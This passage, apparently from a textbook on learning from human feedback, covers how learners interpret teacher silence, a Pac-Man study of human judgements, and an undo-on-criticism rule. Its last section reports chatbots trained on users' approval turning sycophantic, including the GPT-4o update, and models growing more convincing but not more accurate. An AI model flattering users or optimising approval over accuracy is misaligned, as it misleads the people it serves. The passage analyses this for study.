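The method struggles if the teacher's strategy changes because, as MacGlashan and colleagues note, it assumes feedback doesn't depend on the learner's current policy. Suppose a teacher who mostly praises is silent after 20% of right actions at first, then becomes satisfied and is silent after 90% of them. An action met with silence has an 18% chance of being right at first, but a 50% chance later. If the learner keeps using the old rates, it will treat the satisfied teacher's silence as criticism and may abandon what it has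 learned. COACH avoids this problem but learns nothing from a teacher who uses silence to criticise.

The same calculation shows that a missing chatbot rating is very weak evidence about the quality of an answer. In the earlier example, 80% of answers were good, and users left 99% of the good answers and 97% of the bad ones unrated. An unrated answer therefore has an 80.3% chance of being good. If developers treated every unrated answer as approved, they would mostly be training the chatbot to keep giving the answers it already gives.

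### Silence in Pac-Man

Cederborg and colleagues tested different ways of interpreting silence, using feedback from 26 people. The participants watched recordings of Pac-Man, a game in which a character eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. They pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one, and were silent 30% of the time on average. A program then played 1,000 games, guided by its own rewards and the participants' judgements. It assumed that each judgement had a 70% chance of being correct (C = 0.7).

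The participants first judged the recordings without any instructions about silence. The researchers then told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence as approval, and the other half that it would take silence as a sign that it could have done better. Both groups judged mirror images of the same recordings. The table gives the program's average score while it was learning, with 500 points added for winning a game and 500 subtracted for dying.

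| Source of the judgements | First maze | Second maze |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| A program that knew one way to win | 444 | 372 |
| People with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence meant approval | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence meant disapproval | 459 | 410 |

People were better teachers than the simulated teacher because they approved of several ways to win, while the simulated teacher criticised any move that differed from its own strategy. Telling people that silence meant approval removed most of this advantage. This group was also told to press the "bad" key whenever Pac-Man could have done better, so they may have lost the advantage by criticising good moves that weren't the best, much as the simulated teacher did.

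The researchers also kept the judgements the same and changed how the learner interpreted silence. Counting each silence as approval improved the scores in both mazes. This interpretation worked better even for the people who had been told that silence meant disapproval.

This seems to suggest that people are silent when they are satisfied, but the recordings could also explain it. The recorded players were better than random, so most of their moves were worth copying whatever the teacher thought. Cederborg and colleagues confirmed that a made-up set of judgements approving every move worked better than one disapproving every move. Counting silence as approval may therefore have helped only because it encouraged the learner to imitate the recordings. The researchers say the question needs tests in other settings, with different mixes of good and bad moves. Recordings of a poor player would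 be a useful test, because counting silence as approval should then help only if the teachers meant it that way.

The differences between the instructions are also less certain than they seem from the number of runs, because the program learned 30 times from each person's judgements and each of the two later groups had only 13 people.

### Criticism as a request to undo

The three methods treat criticism as the opposite of praise, but Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal argued that the two have different purposes. A teacher who praises an action usually wants the learner to carry on, while one who criticises it often wants the learner to go back and try something else.

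Thomaz and Breazeal gave the robot in Sophie's Kitchen an asymmetric rule. After praise, it updates its estimates and continues. After criticism, it lowers its estimate of the last action and also reverses that action if it can. If the robot picks up a spoon too early and the teacher objects, an ordinary learner becomes less likely to pick up the spoon next time but continues with it in its hand. With the asymmetric rule, the robot also puts the spoon down, so it can immediately choose again from the same position. They reported that the robot failed less often during training with this rule.

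The benefit depends on the action being reversible. A robot can put down a spoon but can't put an egg back in its shell. Late feedback can also make the robot undo the wrong action. If the teacher objects to the spoon just after the robot has picked up the flour, the robot puts down the flour, which it needed, and keeps the spoon.

COACH could use the same rule, since its update doesn't determine the robot's next move. For policy shaping, the teacher's response to the reversal would be extra evidence. If the robot puts down the spoon and the teacher says "good", the original criticism was probably about the spoon.

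### Optimising users' approval

A learner that maximises praise can do harm even when there is no loop to exploit. Suppose a chatbot's users click "thumbs up" on 3% of flattering but poor answers and on 2% of blunt but good ones. Few users would notice a difference of one click in a hundred answers, but a program that maximises thumbs up will give the flattering answer every time, because it picks the higher-scoring answer however small the margin.

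Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had at the time. Users soon complained that it was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In May, the company explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It believed the update's combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

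OpenAI's usual tests had not caught the problem. The update did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update because the other results were good. User approval was a poor check in this case because training had rewarded the model for winning it.

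The update combined several changes, so the case doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. The ratings are a plausible cause because they were new to the reward and people can approve of an answer for reasons other than its quality. Wen and colleagues had earlier found a related problem in models they trained on human approval, which became more convincing without becoming much more accurate.

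Reading the ratings as evidence would lead to a different policy. If half of the chatbot's answers are flattering and poor and the other half are blunt and good, an answer that gets a thumbs up has only a 40% chance of being good. A learner given these rates would count the thumbs up slightly against the answer, but it can't work them out from the ratings alone. The developers would have to ask experts to judge the quality of a sample of answers, then compare those judgements with the users' ratings.
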